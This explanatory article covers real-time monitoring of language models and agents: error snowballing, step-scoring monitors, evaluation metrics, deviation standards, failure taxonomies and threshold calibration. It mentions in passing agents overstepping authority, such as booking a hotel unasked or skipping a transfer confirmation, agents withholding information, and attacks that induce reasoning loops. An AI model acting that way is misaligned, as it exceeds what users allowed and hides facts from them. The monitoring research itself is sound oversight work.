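# Monitoring and correcting language models while they generate

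## What it means to monitor a model while it generates

Online monitoring of a language model means checking its output as it is generated, so that a program or a person can step in before the run is over. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do software agents that browse the web or edit code. People usually check such a system by judging its finished answer, but an online monitor has to work from an unfinished one. Depending on what it detects, the monitor can stop the model, add a warning to the text, send the model back to an earlier point or let it carry on.

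### Writing one token at a time

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model reads the prompt and everything it has already written, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. If $x$ is the prompt and $o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}$ are the tokens already written, the next token comes from the distribution $P(o_t \mid x, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes this process as irrevocable. The model can later write "wait, that was wrong", but the wrong words stay in the text, and everything after them depends on them.

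An early mistake can carry forward through the rest of an answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. Both models answered "Yes" or "No" in their first token, before any working, more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then supported this with the factorisation 13 × 745, which is 9685. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false supporting claims when shown them one at a time in a fresh session, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. They more likely arose because the rest of the answer had to fit a wrong first word.

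Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found something similar over longer stretches. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this effect.

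A common rough estimate of how often a mistake ruins a run assumes that each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that no mistake is corrected. The probability that all $t$ steps are correct is then $p^t$, so a model that is 99% reliable per step has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this estimate is too pessimistic, because errors concentrate in a small share of key tokens and models routinely correct themselves while generating.

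Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that the small open model Gemma-2-9B had got right, corrupted one step, and made the model continue from there. The model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases and ignored or corrected the error in the rest. The rate of wrong answers depended mostly on the difficulty of the task. It was 3.9% on grade-school arithmetic and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Earlier errors also led to wrong answers more often, in 33.5% of runs when the error came a quarter of the way through the solution and 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through.

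Those were planted errors, and a model is presumably worse at catching its own mistakes. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the natural errors of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Over 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the reasoning, and the text after that point stayed coherent from line to line but led to a wrong answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that the first reasoning step has the greatest effect on the conclusion. When Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid step and sampled new continuations, more than 20% of the failed runs reached the right answer at least once. This is a decent argument for intervening during the run, at least for a small model on this kind of problem.

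### What there is to watch

The simplest thing to monitor is the answer, but most current models write a good deal before they reach it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the name "chain of thought" to the series of intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. They got models to produce one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Later reasoning models write long chains without examples because their training rewards it.

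Agents take actions as well as generate text. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a model alternates between thoughts, actions such as web searches, and observations, which are the results of those actions. Only the actions can change anything outside the text, so the gap between a thought and the action that follows is often the last point at which a monitor can prevent harm.

Finally, a monitor can use the model's internal activations. To compute the next token, a model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, each producing 3,584 numbers per token. Users never see these numbers, but whoever runs the model can record them and feed them to a small classifier called a probe. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) used probes to track how far a model's answer had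 formed. Often the answer settled in a single step, well before the written reasoning ended, and cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. So activations can carry information that is hard to get from the text, where the model still appears to be working on the problem.

A trajectory is the sequence a model produces in one run, whether we describe it as tokens, reasoning steps, agent actions or activations. The prefix is the part of the trajectory that the model has produced when a monitor runs.

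### The loop, on one example

In an invented problem, a bakery bakes 8 trays of 24 rolls, throws away 12 burnt ones, packs the rest in bags of 6 and sells each bag for 4 dollars. Its costs are 50 dollars, and a model has to find the profit. The model works through the problem in six steps and makes a mistake at step 3. The last column shows an imaginary monitor's scores.

| Step | What the model writes | Correct value | Score |
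|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 24 = 192 rolls | 192 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 192 − 12 = 180 rolls left | 180 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 180 ÷ 6 = 36 bags | 30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 36 × 4 = 144 dollars | 120 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 144 − 50 = 94 dollars | 70 | 0.24 |
| 6 | The profit is 94 dollars | 70 | 0.22 |

Steps 4 and 5 contain no new mistake. They are correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

The monitor first observes the prefix, the text that exists so far. After step 3, this is the question plus three lines of working. It then computes a signal, a number that summarises how the run is going. Here the signal comes from a process reward model, which is trained to score each reasoning step rather than only the final answer. Third, the monitor uses the signal to decide whether to raise an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest rule possible, which is to raise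 an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm comes at step 3, though choosing a good threshold is a separate problem. Finally, the monitor acts, for example by deleting step 3 and letting the model write it again.

*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a working monitor that runs as a separate process alongside the model. It treats each blank line as the end of a step and evaluates each step with the problem and all earlier steps as context. It then returns a verdict with an error type, a confidence and the offending words. If the verdict is bad, an interrupt signal halts generation.

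Having the model grade itself as it generates would take less computation. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, which had to state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. At the step where they made their first error, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. It dropped by ten points or more on fewer than 9% of errors in one model and on under 2% in the other three. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, but GPT-4 is a much stronger model and judged each claim alone in a fresh session. Monitoring small models in mid-solution therefore requires a signal other than their stated confidence.

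### Prompt filters, later review and training rewards

People confuse online monitoring with several neighbouring practices, and the bakery problem separates them fairly well.

A prompt filter checks the user's request before the model writes its first token. It would pass the bakery question, which is harmless and well posed, and miss the error the model makes later while working out its answer.

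In post-execution review, a reviewer judges a finished run from its complete record. The job is easier because the reviewer has all six steps and can recompute the answer from scratch. A bad verdict can lead to a fresh attempt, but it cannot undo anything an agent has already done. Schirmer and colleagues note that many of the safeguards developers run alongside deployed models detect problems after the fact in this way. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the record of a finished run to an aircraft's black box and an online monitor to a cockpit alarm.

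Training rewards are the easiest to confuse with monitoring because the same scorer can be used for both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which score only the final answer, from process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. Training with either kind changes the model's parameters so that it tends to write better solutions in future. Monitoring leaves the parameters unchanged and is meant to correct the current run.

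### Measuring a monitor

Suppose the model attempts 100 problems like the bakery one. Sixty runs are sound and 40 are faulty. The monitor raises an alarm on 6 of the sound runs and 30 of the faulty ones.

The false alarm rate is the share of sound runs on which the monitor raises an alarm at any point, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. A long run therefore gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. The detection rate, which statisticians call power and some papers call recall, is the share of faulty runs that set off an alarm, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 out of 36, or 83%.

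Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If only 40 runs in 1,000 were faulty, a monitor with the same two rates would raise 30 correct alarms and 96 false ones, and its precision would fall to 24%. A monitor with high precision on a test set full of failures can therefore raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where faults are rarer.

Detection delay is the fraction of a faulty run that has passed when the monitor raises an alarm. In the bakery run it is 3 steps out of 6, or 0.5, which is the lowest delay possible for a monitor that waits for a visible error. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over only the faulty runs that the monitor caught. A monitor that catches only blatant early errors will therefore have a low average delay even though it misses the other errors, so the delay means little without the detection rate.

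AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the signal without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random faulty run as more suspicious than a random sound one. The 40 faulty and 60 sound runs make 2,400 pairs of one faulty and one sound run. If the monitor orders 2,040 of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

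All of these measures depend on first deciding which runs are faulty, and this is not always obvious. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of several models on grade-school arithmetic. Models of the R1 family still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though they did not correct the error in their text. An alarm on such a run correctly flags a faulty step, but it is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to predict wrong answers.

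### Where the idea comes from

Process reward models came out of work on training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one kind of scorer to predict whether the final answer would be right and another to predict whether the steps so far were right. Feedback on outcomes alone gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers as feedback on steps, but models that learned directly from outcomes more often reached right answers through wrong steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scaled up the approach with 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They used the scorer to pick the best of many solutions after generation had finished, and the picks were right on 78.2% of a set of hard mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues had briefly tried choosing among candidates after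 every step, but this gave 1 to 2% more wrong answers than choosing among complete solutions.

Output moderation is a separate line of work in which a classifier such as Llama Guard estimates whether a model's reply is harmful. The monitoring loop is much older than language models. Control engineers have long compared a machine's sensor readings with predictions from a model of the machine, and treated a large enough discrepancy as a fault.

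### Acting early on less evidence

Acting sooner prevents more, but it rests on a shorter prefix. Statisticians who classify a series of measurements before it is complete have a compact way to write this down. In the survey *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), the cost of deciding at time $t$ is

$$C_m(\hat{y} \mid y) + C_d(t),$$

where the first term is the cost of predicting class $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$, and the second is the cost of having waited until $t$. At each moment the system must choose to predict or wait for more data (*End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, 2026). In the bakery example waiting is nearly free, since steps 4 to 6 are a few dozen tokens. If an agent were to order 36 printed bags at step 4, waiting until step 6 would cost the price of the surplus bags. A false alarm has its price too, because interrupting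 sound reasoning can spoil it.

What the monitor is trying to predict also matters. Every line through step 2 is correct, so a monitor that checks the steps so far should flag nothing at that point. Only a monitor that forecasts the outcome could have a reason to intervene. Forecasting is hard. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested common uncertainty signals on web-research agents built on five open models of 27 billion to a trillion parameters. Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60. The best signal, the agent's stated confidence, was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through and reached 0.85 only at the end. Their favoured explanation is that agents keep switching lines of search (a switch was detected in 86.8% of runs on one benchmark), so low confidence halfway often concerns a path that the agent later drops. They recommend waiting until the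 run ends and restarting if confidence is low.

A monitor that learns from past failures can do better than these off-the-shelf signals. Huang and colleagues trained one on the outcomes of earlier agent runs. With its threshold set for a false alarm rate of about 10%, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, and gave more warning than the older methods they compared it with. They could also set how many steps ahead it predicted failure. Predicting further ahead brought earlier alarms, but on some benchmarks the monitor caught fewer failures.

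## What counts as a deviation

Every monitor needs a standard to measure deviations from, and the choice of standard largely determines which runs it flags. In the bakery problem, the model incorrectly divided 180 by 6 and got 36. A monitor will detect this error only if it compares each step with correct arithmetic. The run breaks no content policy, follows the steps a teacher would prescribe in the right order, and has the same length and operations as a successful run.

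### Five standards

Under one standard, a deviation is a false reasoning step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 numbered solutions that three frontier models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. They looked for the earliest step where the model commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. To use this standard, a designer needs a person or model able to check every step, which is difficult on hard problems.

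A content policy lists what the output must not contain, such as instructions for making a weapon. The designer has to write the list and settle the borderline cases, but doesn't need to know the right answer to any prompt. *Beyond Content Safety* treats content and reasoning as independent, since a model can reason soundly and still produce harmful text, or reach a harmless answer through corrupted reasoning.

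A prescribed plan or procedure sets out the steps a run must include, and often their order. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 596 agent runs, gives the example of an agent that submits a bank transfer without confirming the recipient's account and the amount. The user asked for the transfer and the agent had the means to make it, so the only fault is the skipped confirmation. This standard requires the designer to know in advance how to do the task properly.

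The typical path of successful runs requires less insight but more data. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used about 7,000 runs by 22 models on 108 tasks involving software tools. The reference for each task was the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. A run's closeness to it is the number of tools the two share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference is search, read and edit, a run that uses search, read and email shares two tools out of four and scores 0.5. The designer needs several successful runs of the same task, but no theory of why they succeeded. (Other researchers measure distance from successful runs in the model's internal activations, as in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026).)

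Finally, a monitor can look for statistically unusual runs. The designer collects healthy runs, which need not be attempts at the same task, and chooses features such as length or the number of tool calls. The monitor then flags any run whose features fall far outside the usual range. This approach requires the least knowledge of the task, but it can flag unusual runs that have nothing wrong with them.

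### Hard cases

The table shows the mistake a monitor using each standard is prone to make on five difficult kinds of run. A dash means the monitor usually gets the case right. The monitor should raise an alarm when a run reaches the right answer through a false step, but not on the other four kinds.

| Case | False step | Content policy | Plan | Typical path | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
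| Wrong idea tried and dropped | False alarm if the idea included a false claim | – | False alarm | False alarm | – |
| Right answer through a false step | – | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Alarming opening to a harmless reply | – | False alarm | – | – | False alarm |
| Long search that the task needs | – | – | False alarm | Depends on the measure | False alarm |
| Unusual but valid solution | – | – | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

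Yeadon and colleagues count it as exploration, not error, when a solution proposes an approach, tests it, finds it inadequate and continues without it. A false claim made while exploring is still an error. For example, a model may apply conservation of energy correctly and then discard the approach, but applying it incorrectly is an error even if the model discards the result. A missing proof is not an error unless the claim itself is false.

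The rule still flags some runs that need no help. In a problem about quantum channels, one model claimed that a matrix had rank one, worked out the correct rank several steps later and finished with the right bound. Researchers differ on how to label the text after such a repair. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels every prefix that contains an error as erroneous, even if the model later corrects the error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. The second method seems better suited to monitoring, since a run that has recovered doesn't need interrupting, but it doesn't help at the false step itself, when nobody knows whether the model will repair it. Lee's measure has a related weakness. Once the agent has used a tool, that tool stays in the run's set, so an abandoned attempt counts against the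 run until the end.

Of the 154 physics solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. Eight of the errors were in an exploratory branch or were repaired by the model, seven were side claims that the answer didn't need, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that left the result unchanged. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the question was, in effect, whether a mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency of a violin. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity, but the frequency happens to fall too. A monitor for false steps should flag all 24 solutions, including the 22 in which the error did not undermine the answer.

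Standards based on success have the opposite problem, because they treat these runs as good examples. The same problem arises when researchers label steps by sampling several continuations of a prefix and counting how many reach the correct final answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this method can label a false step as correct if the model corrects it later.

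A harmless reply can have an alarming opening. Suppose a user asks how to close a frozen program on a Linux computer, and the reply begins "To kill all the children, first find the parent", where the children are processes that the program started. A monitor that applies a content policy to the first few words may well stop this reply. A monitor for abnormality could also stop it if its healthy runs came from everyday conversation.

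Long searches are hard to judge because length is some evidence of failure. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) found that failed runs were systematically longer than successful ones because of retries and stalls. But a turn-by-turn comparison of internal activations showed that successful runs explored more widely, while failed runs narrowed. A monitor that penalizes wide searching could therefore stop runs that would have succeeded. *Beyond Content Safety* requires the reasoning length to suit the problem's complexity, but a designer rarely knows that complexity beforehand.

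In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators accepted a first unsuccessful query as exploration and marked every later repeat of it as an error. The rule is sensible for labelling but may not predict failure very well. Lee found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs, though some of those retries may have used a different query.

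The data on unusual but valid solutions is better. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), a model followed written directions through simulated buildings, and about 9% of its successful runs had less than 50% agreement with the reference path. One of these, with 27.5% agreement, detoured back to the kitchen before stopping 0.7 metres from the goal. When Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, the successful ones were closer to the reference in only 59.8% of cases. If a task has two good routes, such as a web search and a direct database query, the reference may keep only the tools that both routes use.

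*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) defined rules for when a coding agent drifts from good practice, including when it violates its plan, and found drifts in 86% and 78% of ordinary runs on two benchmarks. Runs that solved the problem followed the expected workflow more closely, but a monitor that raised an alarm at every drift would interrupt most runs.

### Where a deviation begins

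Yeadon and colleagues labelled their solutions in two independent ways. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing GPT-5.5's own independent labels. On the solutions labelled both ways, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79.3%. Where both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected from choosing steps at random.

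The gap between 79.3% and 51.4% is partly due to chance agreement being more likely on a yes-or-no question. The final labels mark an error in 45% of solutions. If each arm found errors at about that rate, they would agree by chance about half the time on whether a solution had an error. By this rough estimate, the arms covered a little under 60% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement on whether there was an error, and 43% on where it was. The step figure is also based on few cases, since the two arms and the final label all chose the same step in 19 solutions, which suggests that 51.4% means 19 out of 37.

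Physicists and language models see different things, but human annotators also disagree with each other. In a pilot study with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators chose the same step 43.4% of the time and came within one step of each other 64.3% of the time. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

Labels for agents are no more consistent. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs by teams of agents and differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, and the two will then blame different steps. *ReCast* (2026) had three language models name the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, and there was no majority on 384. Annotators can reach full agreement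 through discussion, as they did for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), but this doesn't prove that there was only one reasonable answer.

Some of the disagreement arises because a deviation can be defined as either the first false step or the decisive error. *DeFA* (2026) looks for the decisive error, meaning a step where a correct alternative was available and would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, a language model picks the one that explains the failure most directly. The two definitions seem to select different steps in an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators. Step 2 of a solution uses 2*R* instead of *R* as the height from which a body falls, and the later steps keep that value. Step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. Step 2 is the first false step, but step 7 would presumably be the decisive error.

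The onset of a deviation can also depend on a setting. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) counts a navigating agent as off course only after a set number of consecutive moves away from the next waypoint, and dates the deviation from the first of them. An online monitor that follows this rule can identify the start of a deviation only after several more bad moves.

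Lee argues that many agent failures have no single starting point. Successful and failed runs did not differ detectably in how close they were to the reference at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through, and a clear gap appeared only towards the end. Each call to a tool outside the reference set also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it, which looks like gradual drift. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that most failures in competition mathematics began early. The tasks are different, but Lee's measure matters too. It records only the names of tools, so it misses calls to the right tool with the wrong input, and it has few names to compare early in a run. Some of the drift may therefore result from early mistakes that the measure missed.

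This limits what we can conclude when a monitor locates "the" point of deviation. A monitor that reproduced one arm's physics labels perfectly would still match the other arm's step only about half the time. Detection delay is uncertain too, because it is measured from when the fault began. A range of plausible steps, reported with the standard and the labelling rule, would be more accurate. Rolling back to before the earliest plausible step is safer, though it discards some sound work.

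Ambiguous labels are only part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues planted the faults in most of their risky runs, so they knew where those faults were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored only 46 out of 100 at finding the risky steps and naming the broad type of fault, even with a tolerance of three steps either way. It scored 80 at telling risky runs from safe ones.

### Nine kinds of reasoning error

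A designer who chooses to monitor for false reasoning still has to specify what the monitor should detect. *Beyond Content Safety* divides unsafe reasoning into nine types, in three groups. The examples here apply these types to the bakery problem.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | Misinterpretation | Finds the revenue instead of the profit |
| | Missing constraint | Forgets the 12 burnt rolls |
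| | Symbol mapping error | Writes "8 trays of 24" as 8 + 24 |
| Carrying out the reasoning | Logical fallacy | Argues that selling out brings a profit, so a profit means the bakery sold out |
| | Calculation error | 180 ÷ 6 = 36 |
| | Inconsistency | Has 30 bags in one line and 32 in a later one |
| Managing the process | Reasoning loop | Works out 8 × 24 again and again |
| | Goal deviation | Wanders off into the size of the oven |
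| | Premature conclusion | States a profit with no working |

These nine types cover breaches of logical consistency and efficiency. The definition of safe reasoning also includes resistance to manipulation, but manipulation has no separate type because an attacker could cause any of the nine.

Human annotators applied the scheme to 4,155 pieces of reasoning, some natural and some produced under attack. Of the natural errors on olympiad-level mathematics, 34.6% were logical fallacies and 25.2% were calculation errors, while the three process types together made up at most 1.7%. By contrast, an attack that locks a model into repetition produced reasoning loops in 69.6% of cases, and one that plants corrupted examples in the prompt produced goal deviation in 60.8%. *Beyond Content Safety* concludes that process errors are strong signs of an attack. This is too strong as a general rule, because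 the natural errors all came from Qwen and Llama models solving mathematics problems, and agents often repeat themselves with no attacker present.

The taxonomy deliberately excludes harmful content and leaves agents' tool use to future work. It also has no obvious place for a false fact recalled from memory, such as a wrong physical law, which Yeadon and colleagues count as an error. Its types don't record whether the model later corrected the mistake or whether the answer depended on it. The monitor built on this taxonomy is instructed to ignore speculation such as "maybe X is true" and flag only what the model presents as a definite conclusion, so it allows some exploration that a stricter monitor would interrupt.

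### MAST and failures in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known taxonomy of agent failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It covers systems in which several agents, each with its own role, work on a task together. Six experts read 150 records of runs by these systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and from these identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The researchers then used the taxonomy to label 1,642 runs with the help of a language model.

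System design issues made up 44.2% of the failures. In these, agents disobeyed the task's specification or their assigned role, repeated finished steps, lost the conversation history or did not recognise when to stop. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3%. Here, agents restarted the conversation, failed to ask for clarification, drifted off the task, withheld information, ignored another agent's input or acted against their own stated reasoning. The remaining 23.5% were verification failures, where agents stopped too early, checked too little or checked wrongly. Repeating finished steps was the most common single failure, at 15.7%.

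Three annotators applying MAST reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is far higher than the agreement on physics steps, but the task was easier. As In and colleagues note, MAST labels the run as a whole, so its annotators had to agree on what went wrong but not on the step where it began. The annotators also refined the definitions together over three rounds of five runs each. Without that preparation, agreement on the type of failure can be poor too. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges disagreed even when given identical inputs and definitions.

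Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, and they concentrated on failures that better system design could reduce. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, gathered 1,196 failures from public software projects on GitHub and found that 63% were of types that MAST doesn't include. Many of the GitHub failures involved tools, outside services or infrastructure. People report bugs of that kind on GitHub, so the share of all failures that fall outside MAST may be lower. MAST also assumes that the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further failures that arise only when agents act for different people and keep private information from one another.

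MAST defines failure as not achieving the task's objectives, which is a more basic gap for a monitor meant to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to compare hotels and booked one instead. If it had also delivered the comparison, it would have met the objective despite making a booking the user never authorised.

MAST's categories also make poor alarms on their own, because they turn up in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) looked for them in investigations by agents running on three models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% to 94% of failed runs, depending on the model, but also in 14% to 50% of successful ones.

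## Turning a running score into an alarm

In the bakery example, the monitor raised an alarm when the score fell below 0.5, but that threshold was arbitrary. A designer needs a rule for deciding from the scores when to raise an alarm, and it has to work over a whole run, in which the monitor may check the output dozens or hundreds of times.

### Repeated checks and rare faults

Suppose a monitor has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm at each step of a sound run, independently of the other steps. The chance that it raises no alarm in 30 steps is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, so it flags about 45% of sound runs of that length. Few people would put up with that many false alarms, even though the error rate per step is low.

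*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) does the same calculation for a 5% error rate per check. The monitor would flag 22.6% of sound runs over 5 checks, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring steps tend to score well or badly together, and this usually reduces the inflation. If the rate per check is $p$ and there are $n$ checks, the rate for the whole run can be anywhere between $p$ and $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger), so a designer has to measure the whole-run rate directly.

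*Who Drifted*, a 2026 paper on monitoring evaluation pipelines, repeatedly applied a standard statistical test to streams of results in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test built for continuous checking raised a false alarm on 3%.

Even when the false alarm rate is controlled, precision falls as faults become rarer. If 1% of 10,000 runs are faulty, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, a precision of about 15%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a correct intervention helps and how much a wrong one harms.

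The same arithmetic makes a monitor look better when most runs fail. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a coding agent built on a small model, Ministral 3 8B. The agent failed 98 of 120 software tasks. The monitor stopped only 29 of the failing runs (a 30% detection rate) and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded (a 14% false alarm rate), yet 29 of its 32 alarms were correct, a precision of about 91%. If the agent had failed one task in ten, the same two rates would give a precision of about 19%.

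### A single threshold for the whole run

A monitor that raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold $\lambda$ flags a run exactly when the run's lowest score is below $\lambda$. The designer can therefore account for repeated checking by collecting calibration runs with known outcomes, finding the lowest score in each sound run, and choosing $\lambda$ so that few of these scores fall below it.

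Schirmer and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by conformal risk control, a general method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). If $n$ is the number of sound calibration runs, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ the share of them that the monitor flags, and $\varepsilon$ the highest false alarm rate the designer will accept, the threshold is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon\right\}.$$

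With 99 sound runs and a 10% target, the left-hand side is $(k+1)/100$ if the monitor flags $k$ runs, so $k$ can be at most 9. The designer sorts the lowest score from each run and sets the threshold at the tenth smallest, which leaves nine below it.

The extra 1 stands for the new run, which has not happened yet. If the new run is one of 100 sound runs in random order, it is equally likely to be in any position. So if the monitor flags at most 10 of the 100, the new run has at most a 10% chance of being flagged. The designer can't see the new run's scores, so the formula counts it as flagged and allows at most nine flags among the other 99. To set a useful threshold, the designer needs at least 9 sound runs for a 10% target and 19 for a 5% target.

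Another way to deal with repeated checks is to divide the allowed false alarm rate among the steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the two approaches for image generators, which build up a picture over many steps. Both keep the false alarm rate within the target. But dividing a 10% target among 30 steps leaves only 0.33% for each, and setting a threshold that strict takes at least 299 sound runs.

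Conformal risk control holds the false alarm rate to the target only on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so the rate with any one set may be higher. With 99 runs in the set, the monitor's true false alarm rate is typically between about 7% and 13%, and it exceeds 10% nearly half the time.

The high-probability version is stricter. The designer picks a small risk $\delta$ of ending up with a bad threshold, calculates an upper confidence bound $U(\lambda, n, \delta)$ on the true false alarm rate, and takes

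$$\hat{\lambda} = \max\{\lambda : U(\lambda, n, \delta) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

With 99 sound runs, a 10% target and $\delta$ at 5%, an exact binomial bound allows 4 false alarms instead of 9. If the true false alarm rate were 10%, the designer would see 4 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time, but 5 or fewer about 6% of the time, which is more than $\delta$ allows. Permitting fewer false alarms lowers the threshold, so the monitor misses more faults. This bound also needs more data, at least 29 sound runs for a 10% target and 59 for a 5% target. One of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent calibration cases, so no threshold qualified and the monitor could never raise an alarm.

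Designers who worry more about missed faults than false alarms can instead calibrate on faulty runs and take the smallest threshold that keeps missed detections below a target. Schirmer and colleagues found that this also works, but that a low target for misses led to a high false alarm rate.

### Adding up evidence with e-processes

A fixed threshold is applied to each score separately. But several mediocre scores in a row may be better evidence of a fault than one bad score, and a sequential test can account for this by keeping a running total.

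Statisticians often describe such a test as a series of bets against the run being sound. The bettor starts with 1 dollar and stakes all of it at every step, at odds that are fair if the run is sound. On sound runs, the money therefore doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars on a sound run is at most $\alpha$, however long the run lasts. The bettor's money is an e-process, a running total that is never negative and, on sound runs, averages at most 1 whenever one stops.

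For example, suppose each step has a 20% chance of a low score in a sound run and a 60% chance in a faulty one, independently of the other steps. A low score then multiplies the total by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and any other score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. On sound runs, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. If the total starts at 1 and the first four scores are low, low, not low and low, it goes to 3, 9, 4.5 and 13.5, so the alarm comes at the fourth step.

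Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built a monitor of this kind that works with the scores from any verifier (a model that judges another model's work). Its running total after step $t$ is

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability density of the scores so far in runs that end in a wrong answer, and $p_1$ the density in runs that end in a right one. On faulty runs, the logarithm of this ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process.

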